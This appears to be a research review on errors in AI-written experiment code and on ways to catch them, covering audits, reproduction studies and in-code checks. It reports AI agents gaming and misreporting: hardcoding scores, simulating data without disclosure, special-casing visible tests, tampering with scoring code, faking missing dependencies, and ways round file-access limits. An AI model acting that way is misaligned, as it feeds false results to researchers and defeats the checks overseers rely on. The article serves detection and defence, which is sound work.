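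Agents also still often invent data when a task supplies none. In 69% of the runs, the judge found circular validation or a similar shortcut, such as testing a model on data that the agent had simulated. Some agents may have disclosed the simulation, so this figure does not show how often agents used mock data without disclosing it.

These studies can't establish a trend because none of them gave models from 2024 to 2026 the same tasks, tools and time limits and then audited all the papers in the same way. For anyone checking a new paper, the current mix of faults matters more than the trend. In *Into the Unknown*, searching only for hardcoded results would have missed 112 of the 114 submissions that failed.

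## How many of them reach published findings

Nobody knows how many published findings are wrong because of AI-written experiment code. The closest evidence comes from an experimental conference, where 16 of the 27 accepted papers that came with code contained at least one faulty result. Auditors have found many errors in ordinary conference papers, but did not separate AI-written from human-written code.

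### The three parts of an estimate

An estimate needs the share of papers that rest on AI-written code, the share of those with an error that changes a conclusion, and the share of such errors that reviewers miss. Take 10,000 papers that reviewers would accept if they noticed no fault. If half of them rest on AI-written code, 10% of that half contain an error that changes a conclusion, and reviewers miss 80% of the errors, then the number of wrong papers published is

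10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 400.

These inputs are invented, and very different ones are just as easy to defend. Shares of 20%, 2% and 50% give 20 wrong papers, while 80%, 30% and 90% give 2,160.

No one seems to have measured what share of papers rely on AI-written code. Some coding tools mark the changes they make, but a researcher can also paste in a model's code without leaving a trace. Auditors have measured how often AI-written papers contain errors, but not how often those errors change a conclusion. That would require repairing the code, rerunning the experiment and checking whether the paper's claim still holds. The only direct measurement of the share of errors that reviewers miss is limited to the AI reviewers at one conference.

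### The accepted Agents4Science papers

The 16 faulty papers make up 59.3% of the accepted submissions that Chen and colleagues audited. As a guide to similar papers, a sample of 27 leaves a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 16/27, n = 27 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 0.58 ± 0.17, or about 41% to 75%.

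The interval does not account for errors in the audit itself. The auditing agent could not settle more than two-thirds of the claims in these papers, so some of the 11 papers without a detected fault may have one. But a single miscopied number is enough to count a paper among the 16, even if correcting it would not change the paper's conclusion.

In the audit, 22 of the 27 rejected submissions had a fault. Review may have filtered out some of the faulty papers, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers may also have rejected weak papers for other reasons, and weak papers may contain more faults.

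Agents4Science is a poor stand-in for an ordinary journal. Many of its participants presumably wanted to see what AI agents could do as primary authors. A researcher who uses an agent for one script in a larger project has more chances to notice a wrong number, and more to lose by publishing it. These differences suggest a lower error rate elsewhere. But Agents4Science authors were open about the role of AI, and the audited papers all came with code. Outsiders have little chance of finding errors in code that authors don't share. The submissions also date from 2025, and several newer models make fewer of these errors.

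### What AI reviewers noticed

Chen and colleagues found 1,027 faulty claims in 38 papers across the accepted and rejected submissions. They then used a language model to check whether the conference's AI reviewers had raised a concern about each claim. The reviewers had done so for 142 claims (13.8%).

| Where the fault lies | Faulty claims | Share that the AI reviewers questioned |
|---|---|---|
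| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Reported result | 117 | 32.5% |

Of the 49 reviews that questioned a faulty claim, 63.3% did so because the paper contradicted itself. Only two reviews pointed to a mismatch between the code and the text. A hardcoded score doesn't necessarily cause a contradiction, which probably explains why the reviewers did worst on faults in the experiment.

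The 13.8% is a share of claims, and faulty claims cluster in the same papers, so the share of faulty papers that received some warning could be much higher. But a reviewer could get credit for doubting a number without knowing that the code had made it up, and a conference can still accept a paper whose results a reviewer doubted.

AI reviewers have improved since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025, models found around 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best model found 99% in the test's single-error papers. Detection rates were lower in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all the systems together 93.

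All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Many silent errors look like omissions to a reader. In the earlier safety evaluation example, the paper would report a 14% compliance rate without mentioning the 60 prompts that timed out. A model can become very good at finding contradictions in papers and still miss this kind of error. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer can catch every error by questioning everything.

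### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Peer reviewers have also approved an AI-generated paper in which the system's makers later found a serious flaw. Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

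The paper used made-up arithmetic expressions to test whether an extra term in the loss would help a network generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), whose AI system wrote the paper, examined its code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, as they report in *The AI Scientist-v2*.

That overlap could hide a real benefit. Suppose that 57% of the test expressions also appear in the training set, and that the network has memorised all of them. If it solves 60% of the new expressions, its score is

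0.57 + 0.43 × 0.60 = 82.8%.

If the extra term raised the share of new expressions solved to 70%, the score would be 87.1%. A 10-point improvement would appear as 4.3 points, which ordinary variation between runs might obscure. The leak therefore weakens the paper's main conclusion, although leaks usually make a method look better than it is.

Yamada and colleagues found other errors too. One figure caption misinterpreted the validation loss, and another figure contradicted the paper's account of which model did better. The paper also suggested that the extra term acted on the network's hidden states, its running memory of the expression, but the code applied it to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. One reviewer made the same mistake when summarising the method. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap or the error in the caption.

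Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, their later account in *Nature*, that they filtered the system's output by hand at several stages before the reviewers saw it. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. The overlap remained after both this filtering and peer review. A check for correct implementation can miss such an overlap, because code can implement an idea correctly and still test it on examples the model has already seen.

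One paper cannot show how often such errors pass review. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference.

Outside researchers have tested the earlier version of the system rather than the workshop papers. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan ran eight experiments with it, and three failed with programming or execution errors. Papoyan also summarises an earlier replication by Beel and colleagues, in which five of twelve runs failed. Beel and colleagues found inconsistent numbers in some of the finished papers, though the papers looked professional enough to convince a superficial reviewer. The crashes are less of a concern for the published record, because a run that crashes usually produces no paper.

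### Errors in published research generally

Research had many of the same errors before agents began to write experiment code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* counts about 650 papers that used machine learning and had leakage, across 30 fields. An earlier count by the same writers had found leakage in 17 fields. One line of research claimed to predict civil wars with a score well over 90%, where guessing would score 50%, but the high score came from leakage.

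The count depends on which fields researchers check. Most of the 30 fields are medical, which the article attributes to closer scrutiny in medicine. In many fields, researchers who looked systematically found leakage in most of the studies they sampled. The article also notes that peer reviewers aren't expected to check code, so they rarely discover coding errors, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

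#### Mistakes in the text of AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

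Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged about 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers for a mistake that might affect a reader's understanding of the results. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of 60 papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so it probably misses many real ones.

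These figures are weak evidence about experiment code, because the checker read only the papers. It would pass a table of hardcoded scores if the numbers were consistent. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics, such as a wrong formula or a gap in a proof, and only 9.3% were in tables or figures.

The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but its effect can't be separated from other changes over the same period, because the study did not record which authors had used AI. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, which left reviewers with less time for each paper. Longer files explain at most part of the rise, since the count also went up when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The ICLR average rose from 4.1 mistakes in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, a period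 that includes several years before language models could write useful experiment code.

#### Mismatches between papers and code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues provide a better baseline in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, because their auditing agent compared papers with code. They randomly chose 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, 87 of which had code available. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. For just 8% of papers, it found the code behind every result it tried to trace.

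Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Most of the findings are therefore real, but many concern missing code. A result cannot be checked without its code, though it may still be correct. Other findings are mismatches of the kind Chen and colleagues call fabrication.

These seven discrepancies per paper are not evidence that people do worse than AI, because the audits of NeurIPS and AI-written papers used different rules, and some of the NeurIPS authors probably used AI to write their code. Comparing the two audits does show that a mismatch between paper and code is no sign that an AI wrote either of them.

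### The ICML 2026 audits

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to try to reproduce papers on a much larger scale. It examined all 168 papers that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had selected for oral presentation from nearly 24,000 submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims.

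The system completed 105 reproductions, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we don't read papers any more", 2026), a Chinese news article. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. A second news article, 量子位's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. It concludes that 58 of these papers could no longer be reproduced. Those are the papers in which the system reproduced 40% or less of the claims, so some of their results may well have held up.

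Some papers did not match their own code or models. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the published version of the model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another contained a reliability table based on a judge model that did not appear in the code, and no script in the repository could have produced the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments.

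#### The open reproduction challenge

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, organised a broader effort with the research site AlphaXiv. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 35,908 claims from 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and that agents fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, an agent falsified or contested at least one claim.

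The confirmed problems include two silent errors that AI-generated experiment code is prone to. In one paper, the loss function in the code differed from the one in the theory. In another, padding tokens, the filler added to make texts equally long, distorted the evaluation. Other problems, such as a flawed theorem about robustness, did not involve code.

The challenge's rules make the 23% hard to interpret. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for each claim that an agent fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a small-scale reproduction, and none for an inconclusive result. This gave participants a reason to reach a verdict even when the evidence was unclear. In its guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face told them to attempt a reproduction even when a paper had no code, data or trained model to start from. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242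 papers, and later reviews disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

#### What a failed reproduction means

A reproduction can fail because the paper is wrong, but also because a file is missing, a software library has changed or the experiment costs too much to repeat. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML oral papers at about $8,900, and 17 papers would each cost more than $100,000. Agents that rebuild an experiment from a paper's description can also make the same silent errors they make in other experiment code, and a wrong formula in the new code can make a correct result look false.

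A successful reproduction also does not show that a result is right. If a paper's code trains on test data, an agent that reruns it will get the same inflated score, and a hardcoded accuracy will be the same on every run. The low success rates in these audits are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of wrong findings.

These audits also cannot show whether AI-written code has made errors more common. To test that, an auditor would have to apply the same method to papers from before and after agents became common, and ask the authors which parts of the code a model had written. The auditor could then check whether, among the later papers, those with AI-written code have more errors than others from the same year and venue.

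### Corrections and retractions

None of these audits traces a published correction or retraction to AI-written experiment code, in AI safety research or any other field. Sakana AI's team withdrew the workshop paper under a prior agreement, not because of errors in the code. According to Abid, some ICML authors confirmed problems that agents had found and began to correct their papers. Anthropic corrected the impossible-task figures in its 2025 system card, which did concern AI safety results. None of these corrections shows whether a person or a model wrote the code.

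The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because faulty papers rarely lead to a formal correction. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says faulty papers are almost never retracted. It also cites a finding that when a paper fails to replicate, only 3% of the later articles that cite it mention the failed attempt. Machine learning conferences offer no regular place to publish a refutation. *Position* (2025) argues that they should create one, and lists several prominent papers that other researchers publicly contested, including one that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

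Even a formal correction might not reveal that a model wrote the faulty line. Authors have to explain what was wrong with the result, such as a test set that overlapped with the training data, but they can do that without mentioning who wrote the code. If several people and an agent worked on the same files, the authors may not know who wrote the line.

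## Checks built into the experiment code

A researcher who doesn't know the correct result of an experiment still knows some facts about it. For example, a thousand test photographs should produce a thousand answers, and no model can predict randomly assigned labels better than chance. Code can check these facts while the experiment runs, before a wrong number reaches a paper.

### Stopping on failure and counting what is missing

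The simplest protection against swallowed exceptions and silent fallbacks is code that stops when a step fails, which programmers call failing loudly. If one failed request shouldn't end a long run, the code can continue but keep count. The earlier safety evaluation, in which 60 of 200 prompts timed out, could collect its replies like this:

```python
replies, failed = {}, []
for prompt in prompts:
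    try:
        replies[prompt] = ask_model(prompt, timeout=30)
    except TimeoutError:
        failed.append(prompt)

print(len(failed), "of", len(prompts), "prompts failed")
if len(failed) > 0.01 * len(prompts):
    raise RuntimeError("too many failed prompts")
```

With 60 timeouts, the run ends before computing a compliance rate, so nobody can report the misleading 14%. A similar count catches dropped rows. If the scoring code expects 1,000 answers and receives 900, it should stop instead of averaging the 900.

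Starting values can also be chosen to make errors visible. If the agent with the forgotten placeholder had typed NaN ("not a number") instead of 0.87, the table would have shown "nan" when training crashed. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon uses this method when it checks the training of language models. Before the software loads a saved model, it fills every parameter with NaN, so any parameter that the loading code skips is still NaN afterwards. Any of Amazon's checks that cannot finish its comparison reports an inconclusive result, never a pass.

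None of this helps if the agent prevents the exception by inventing a substitute for what is missing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents that set up software projects sometimes wrote their own replacements for missing packages, and tests passed only because of those replacements. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it. A program can compare a dataset file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. This catches a missing or invented file, but not code that opens the real file and then ignores it.

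### Tests on inputs the agent has not seen

An agent can write special cases only for tests it knows about, so a researcher can test its code on new inputs. For a metric such as balanced accuracy, the researcher can generate hundreds of random inputs and compare the agent's results with those from an established library. This would expose both the list of memorised answers and the incorrect F1 formula from the earlier examples.

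Tests catch much less when the model can see them. *SpecBench* (2026) found that strong and weak models both got nearly full marks on visible tests and differed only on held-out tests, where even the strongest models scored lower.

A failed hidden test shows that the code is wrong, but not why. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents hard programming puzzles and hid up to ten of each puzzle's tests. On the 145 puzzles with clear specifications, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also treats a failed hidden test as insufficient evidence of a shortcut, and looks for signs such as test values copied into the code. The cause of a failure matters when measuring how often agents cheat, but a researcher who wants a correct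 function should reject all nine solutions.

Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts. One solution by Claude Code tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. Three solutions that relied on such guesses also passed the hidden tests, because the tests covered too few different cases.

For standard calculations, it is safer to have the agent use validated tools than write its own functions. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which an agent analysed the water balance of river basins but did not weight each grid cell by the fraction of it that is land. Its result looked right and was within a few percent of the reference. When the same language models had to use a catalogue of validated tools, the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. The experiment had only seven tasks and required bit-identical answers,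 so some harmless differences may have been counted as errors. An agent can still choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong data.

### Shuffled labels

A negative control is a run that should show no effect. The most useful one for a classifier is to randomly reassign the labels in the dataset file, then run the whole program unchanged. The inputs no longer contain information about their labels, so a sound experiment should score no better than chance.

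Suppose the task is to tell sparrows from robins, with equal numbers of each and 1,000 test photographs. The expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

About 95% of such runs should therefore score within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, or roughly 47% to 53%. A score of 70% is more than 12 standard errors above 50%, so chance cannot explain it.

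One possible cause is leakage. If 40% of the test photographs are also in the training data, with the same shuffled labels, and the model has memorised them, it scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%.

A hardcoded result is another possible cause. An `evaluate` function that draws its scores from a distribution around 0.70 will return about 70% whatever the labels are. The normal run helps distinguish this from leakage. If it also scores about 70%, the score probably doesn't depend on the labels, which points to a hardcoded result or to mock data used in place of the file. If the normal run scores 90%, leakage is more likely.

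The shuffle should include the test labels and come before any preprocessing, so that the control can also expose features chosen on the full dataset. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, a chance pattern in them can make the model consistently right or wrong on the real test labels, and scores will vary more than the formula allows. Chance accuracy can also differ from 50%. On the dataset with 85% sparrows, a sound experiment can score about 85% in the control.

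#### Faults that the control misses

The control can miss a serious leak through near-duplicates. Suppose that, on the earlier dataset with five photographs of each bird, the model scores 95% by recognising individual birds but would score only 80% on new birds. After the shuffle, the five photographs of one bird have unrelated labels, so recognising the bird no longer helps. The model then scores about 50%, and the experiment appears sound.

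To catch this leak, the researcher can give each bird a random label and apply it to all five of its photographs. If the leak is present, the model can then score well above 50% by recognising individual birds. Scores can also vary further from 50% by chance, by about 7 points either way in the worst case instead of 3, because 1,000 photographs of 200 birds may behave like only 200 independent cases.

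A single control run also misses moderate selection. The best of ten independent runs on shuffled labels scores on average

50% + 1.54 × 1.58 points ≈ 52.4%,

which is within the normal range. If the researcher repeats the whole procedure with 20 different shuffles, including the choice of the best run, the average has a standard error of only about 0.35 points without selection, and 52.4% becomes clearly too high.

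The shuffled-label control also misses faults that don't raise the score above chance. A model that cannot learn anything gets the expected 50% on shuffled labels. The incorrect F1 formula gives the right answer when precision and recall are both about 0.5, as is typical for a model that guesses. An agent that knows about the control could also write code that handles it differently from a normal run, so the researcher should swap the label file and start the run without the agent.

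### Searching for duplicates across the split

Since the standard control misses duplicates, the program should look for them directly. It can find exact copies by comparing the files' checksums or, with text, the examples themselves. This check would probably have revealed the overlap in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper in seconds.

Near-copies are harder because the programmer has to decide how similar two examples may be. A strict threshold misses cropped or recoloured photographs, while a loose one removes different birds that happen to look alike. Two photographs of the same bird from different angles may be less similar than photographs of two birds on the same branch. If the dataset records which bird each photograph shows, the program can avoid measuring similarity:

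```python
shared = set(train.bird_id) & set(test.bird_id)
if shared:
    raise ValueError(f"{len(shared)} birds are in both sets")
```

This check works only if whoever writes it knows which kind of overlap matters. If all the robins in both sets came from the same garden, the split would pass even though the model had learned to recognise the garden.

### A known effect that the experiment must recover

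A positive control is a run with a known effect that the experiment should detect. For example, a researcher could add a small white square to every photograph of a robin in both the training and test sets. A working classifier should then score close to 100% on those photographs. If it scores only 80%, the program may be pairing photographs with the wrong labels, failing to train part of the model or cropping out the square.

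Reproducing a published baseline is a more realistic version of this control. If the baseline scored 84% in its original paper but scores 79% here, the researcher should find out why before comparing the new method with it. Otherwise, a bug in the baseline could make the new method's improvement look five points larger than it is.

Code that compares methods needs to be tested on a known difference between methods as well as on a known score. In the earlier calculation for the workshop paper, the overlap reduced a 10-point improvement to 4.3 points. Running the same program with a change known to improve accuracy by 10 points would have revealed this reduction.

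Positive controls are weak at catching errors that inflate scores, because an experiment with data leakage can still detect a strong effect. An agent can also hard-code a published accuracy it knows, so a planted effect whose size the agent doesn't know is a safer control.

The same idea can test the checks themselves. When a check's tolerance might be loose enough to hide a fault, Wen and colleagues insert that fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it catches it.

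### Fitting a single batch

A common check is whether the model can memorise one small batch of 32 photographs. If it cannot, something in the model or the training step is usually broken, and the model has little chance of learning from thousands.

Success in fitting one batch is much weaker evidence than failure, because a partly broken model can still memorise a few examples. Gwardys measured this while testing torchtest2, a tool that runs 18 checks on one batch. He planted faults in 191 models from architecture families he had not used to develop the tool. The one-batch fitting check caught 22% of the faults, and torchtest2 caught 78%.

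| Planted fault | Fitting one batch | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers in the parameter updates | 100% | 94% |
| Learning rate of zero | 96% | 94% |
| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 2% | 94% |
| A layer that the model never uses | 0% | 94% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 0% | 98% |
| Examples in a batch affect one another | 0% | 61% |
| Dropout left on during evaluation | 0% | 0% (warnings in 70%) |

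torchtest2 does better because it tests specific properties directly. It compares the model's parameters with the list that the optimizer holds, which exposes a missing layer. It also replaces one example in the batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. Another check compares the first loss with the value expected from a model that has learned nothing. For two equally likely classes, that is ln 2, or about 0.69.

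The checks take about a second for a typical model. They reported a failure in 11 of the 191 models before Gwardys had planted any bugs. These failures were a mix of false alarms and genuine quirks in the models. In earlier tests, torchtest2 found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a public library. The model's predictions for one photograph depended on the other photographs in its batch.

The 78% was measured on planted faults, mostly of kinds that Gwardys had designed checks for. Real bugs are a harder test. Only three of the 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow were within the tool's scope, and six of the nine silent bugs were outside it. One of those six computed accuracy from arrays with mismatched shapes.

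Gwardys also examined 18 real training errors that another team had published, and again only three were within torchtest2's reach. The others were in places such as the data loading, the training loop and the communication between processors. torchtest2 flagged all the reachable bugs that he could recreate, so its main weakness is that it examines so little of the experiment.

### Rules learned from known-good runs

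The 18 training errors came from the developers of TrainCheck, a tool that monitors the training itself. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training with Confidence* that the tool records library calls and changes to the model during runs believed to be correct. It uses these records to infer rules, such as that every optimizer step must change the model's parameters, and the conditions under which each rule applies. It then checks new runs against the rules.

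TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors in testing, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Tools that monitored the loss and accuracy detected two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning.

One of the errors affected BLOOM-176B, a large language model trained on 384 processors. Several processors held copies of the same parameters, and a bug let the copies drift apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two processors that the copies should match, and it raised an alarm at the third training step in a small reconstruction of the error.

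The results for TrainCheck and torchtest2 are not directly comparable, because Gwardys examined only the 18 errors that TrainCheck had detected and not the two it missed. torchtest2 also needs only a model and one batch, while TrainCheck needs earlier runs that use similar features. With five general tutorial programs as examples, TrainCheck detected only 76% of the errors it could otherwise find, because some errors involved features that the tutorials never used.

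False alarms made up less than 2% of its checks when it learned from five or six similar programs. With fewer or less similar examples, someone has to sort through more irrelevant warnings. In one case, rules from a single example produced 100 alarms, 48 of which had nothing to do with the bug.

Both errors that TrainCheck missed were outside the main training computation. One program miscalculated how many steps to run and stopped early, and the other saved the model incorrectly. TrainCheck does not track ordinary variables, so it would probably also miss an incorrect F1 formula or a hardcoded accuracy. If all the example runs shared a bug, it could learn the buggy behavior as a rule.

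#### Comparison with a trusted reference

A stricter approach compares each part of the training with a separate, trusted implementation. *TTrace* does this by comparing a training step run on several processors with the same step run on one. To allow for rounding, it first runs the single-processor version twice, with tiny changes to the input the second time, and measures how much the results change. A larger difference between the single-processor and multi-processor results suggests a bug. TTrace found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training library.

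Wen and colleagues ran similar comparisons on five recent language models and found 32 silent problems. Checks against a reference were the first to detect 29 of them. At least 16 of the 32 occurred in runs that had passed a check for stable training.

In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b transposed some parameter matrices. The matrices were square, so their dimensions were still correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the stability check. Comparing the first loss with the expected value would have exposed the problem.

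Researchers can check the baseline and the standard parts of an experiment against a trusted implementation, but a new research method usually doesn't have one.

### Locked scoring code and restricted test data

Besides detecting faults, a researcher can prevent some of them by limiting what the agent can edit and read. *RewardHackingAgents*, by Atinafu and Cohen, tested two of these limits on three machine learning tasks. With locked scoring, software outside the agent's workspace computes the score using an untouched copy of the scoring code. With restricted data, any attempt to open the test files during training raises an error.

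They first ran scripted attacks that tried both to alter the scoring code and to read the test data. They ran each set-up 120 times with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both.

| Protection | Runs where altered scoring worked | Runs where training read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| Restricted test data | 100% | 0% |
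| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each limit stopped one fault and had no effect on the other, so an experiment needs both limits. This result is expected from the design and mainly confirms that the limits worked as intended.

These results don't show that the checks would stop a determined agent. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (the 7-billion-parameter version), both far weaker than those behind current research agents. The software also monitored file access only within the program it had started, so it could miss files read by a second program that the agent launched. Scoring should therefore run in a separate process, with test files that the agent's account can't open. The lock must also cover everything the score depends on, including the clock function that o3 replaced in METR's tests.

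The limits added about 2% to the running time when the agent changed nothing. In runs where agents edited the code freely, locking the scoring code added 25–31%.

Both limits can fail to prevent tuning on a visible test score or training on near-copies of test examples. The agent can also get a correct score from the locked code and then report a different one in the paper.

#### The 50% tampering rate

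The earlier finding that unscripted agents tried to alter the scoring code in about half of their runs may reflect a difference between two versions of the agent, rather than a single agent that tampers half the time. Atinafu and Cohen ran the two versions, which apparently differed in their prompts, equally often. If one version always tampered and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 50%.

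The figures fit this explanation well. Each model had 240 runs per set-up, 120 with each version, and the tampering rate was 0.5 for both models. If every run had an independent 50% chance of tampering, it would occur in exactly 120 of 240 runs only about 5% of the time. Both models would have exactly 120 such runs about once in 380 attempts.

This is not proof. The figure may be rounded, since the paper's summary says "≈50%", and a rate of 48% or 52% would be unremarkable. Other all-or-nothing patterns would also give exactly half, such as tampering in every run of three of the six combinations of agent version and task. Separate rates for each version would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

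If one version did account for all the tampering, the 50% mostly reflects the choice of prompts. Adding a third version with no tampering would have lowered it to 33%. The figure also depends on counting any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, including one by a small model that rewrote the file without a clear purpose. Still, the altered scripts tended to report higher scores than the trusted code, so many of the edits were not harmless.

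### Tables generated from result files

Inserting values into the paper directly from results files, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend, is safer if the script also checks which run each value came from:

```python
row = results["new_method"]["held_out"]["accuracy"]
if row["run_id"] != final_run_id or row["n_scored"] != 1000:
    raise ValueError("result is from the wrong run or is incomplete")
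table.add("Ours", row["value"])
```

Each value carries the identifier of the run that produced it, so the script can detect results left over from an earlier run. If training crashes before it writes a result, the script stops instead of substituting a placeholder.

If an earlier step wrote a hardcoded value to the file, the script will still copy it. The script can also read the wrong entry, though the claim-to-evidence checker may catch this. Recording the number of runs next to each value would help readers correct for selection, provided the software, not the agent, counts the runs.

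### Checks and the failures they catch

| Check | Catches | Catches in some cases | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on failure and counting items | Swallowed exceptions, dropped rows | Silent fallbacks; mock data, with a checksum | Wrong formulas, leakage, hardcoded results |
| Tests the agent has not seen | Special-casing of visible tests | Wrong formulas, altered scoring code | Leakage, mock data, selected runs |
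| Shuffled labels | Hardcoded results, training on test items | Mock data; selected runs, if repeated | Near-duplicates, most wrong formulas, models that cannot learn |
| Duplicate search | Exact copies across the split | Near-copies, shared sources | Tuning on the test score |
| Known effect | Mispaired labels, models that cannot learn | Wrong formulas, hardcoded results, weak baselines | Most leakage, selected runs |
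| Fitting one batch | Training steps that change nothing | Faults in single layers | Faults in data, scoring and reporting |
| torchtest2 | Most planted faults in the model and optimizer | Dropout left on | Most faults outside the model |
| TrainCheck | Training steps that break a learned rule | Faults in data loading | Wrong formulas, hardcoded results, misattribution |
| Locked scoring code | Altered scoring code | Hardcoded results | Leakage, selected runs |
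| Restricted test data | Training on the test files | Features chosen on the full dataset | Near-duplicates, tuning on a visible test score |
| Generated tables | Typed-in table values, copying errors | Misattribution, results from old runs | Any fault before the results file |

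## Audits of code and logs after the run

An auditor of a finished experiment must work from the files that the researcher or agent kept. What the auditor can find depends on which of those files they see and whether they run any code.

Suppose the paper on the bird classifier reports an accuracy of 87%. Someone with only the paper can check whether that figure agrees with its other numbers. With the code and execution logs, they can also see which photographs the program scored and how many runs came before the one in the table. They can rerun the code to see whether it still produces 87%, or write a new program from the paper's description alone and compare the two scores.

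| Fault behind the 87% | Reading the paper | Reading the paper, code and logs | Running the code again | Writing the experiment afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typed-in accuracy | Rarely found | Found | Missed, because the code prints 87% again | Found if the new score differs |
| Test photographs in the training data | Rarely found | Usually found | Missed, because the leak repeats | Found if the new program has no leak |
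| The best of ten runs | Missed unless disclosed | Found if the logs cover all ten | Sometimes found, with new seeds | Sometimes found |
| A number copied from the wrong run | Found if it contradicts another number | Usually found | Usually found | Sometimes found |
| A correct number, wrongly interpreted | Sometimes found | Sometimes found | Missed | Missed |

Rewriting the experiment from scratch is the only approach that doesn't depend on the original code, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If the new program gets a different score, the original may be wrong, the paper may leave out an important setting, or the new program may have a bug of its own. Agents often introduce such bugs, so an agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it.

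### Reading with and without code and logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults and also measured how well a language model could detect them. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects by the two systems, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. A mid-2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code. The prompt named the fault and gave rules for recognising it.

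| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

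The false-alarm columns give the share of sound projects that the model wrongly flagged. The model did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with leakage. For selection by test score, the model caught 67% of faulty projects with the logs and code, up from 32% without them, but it raised no fewer false alarms.

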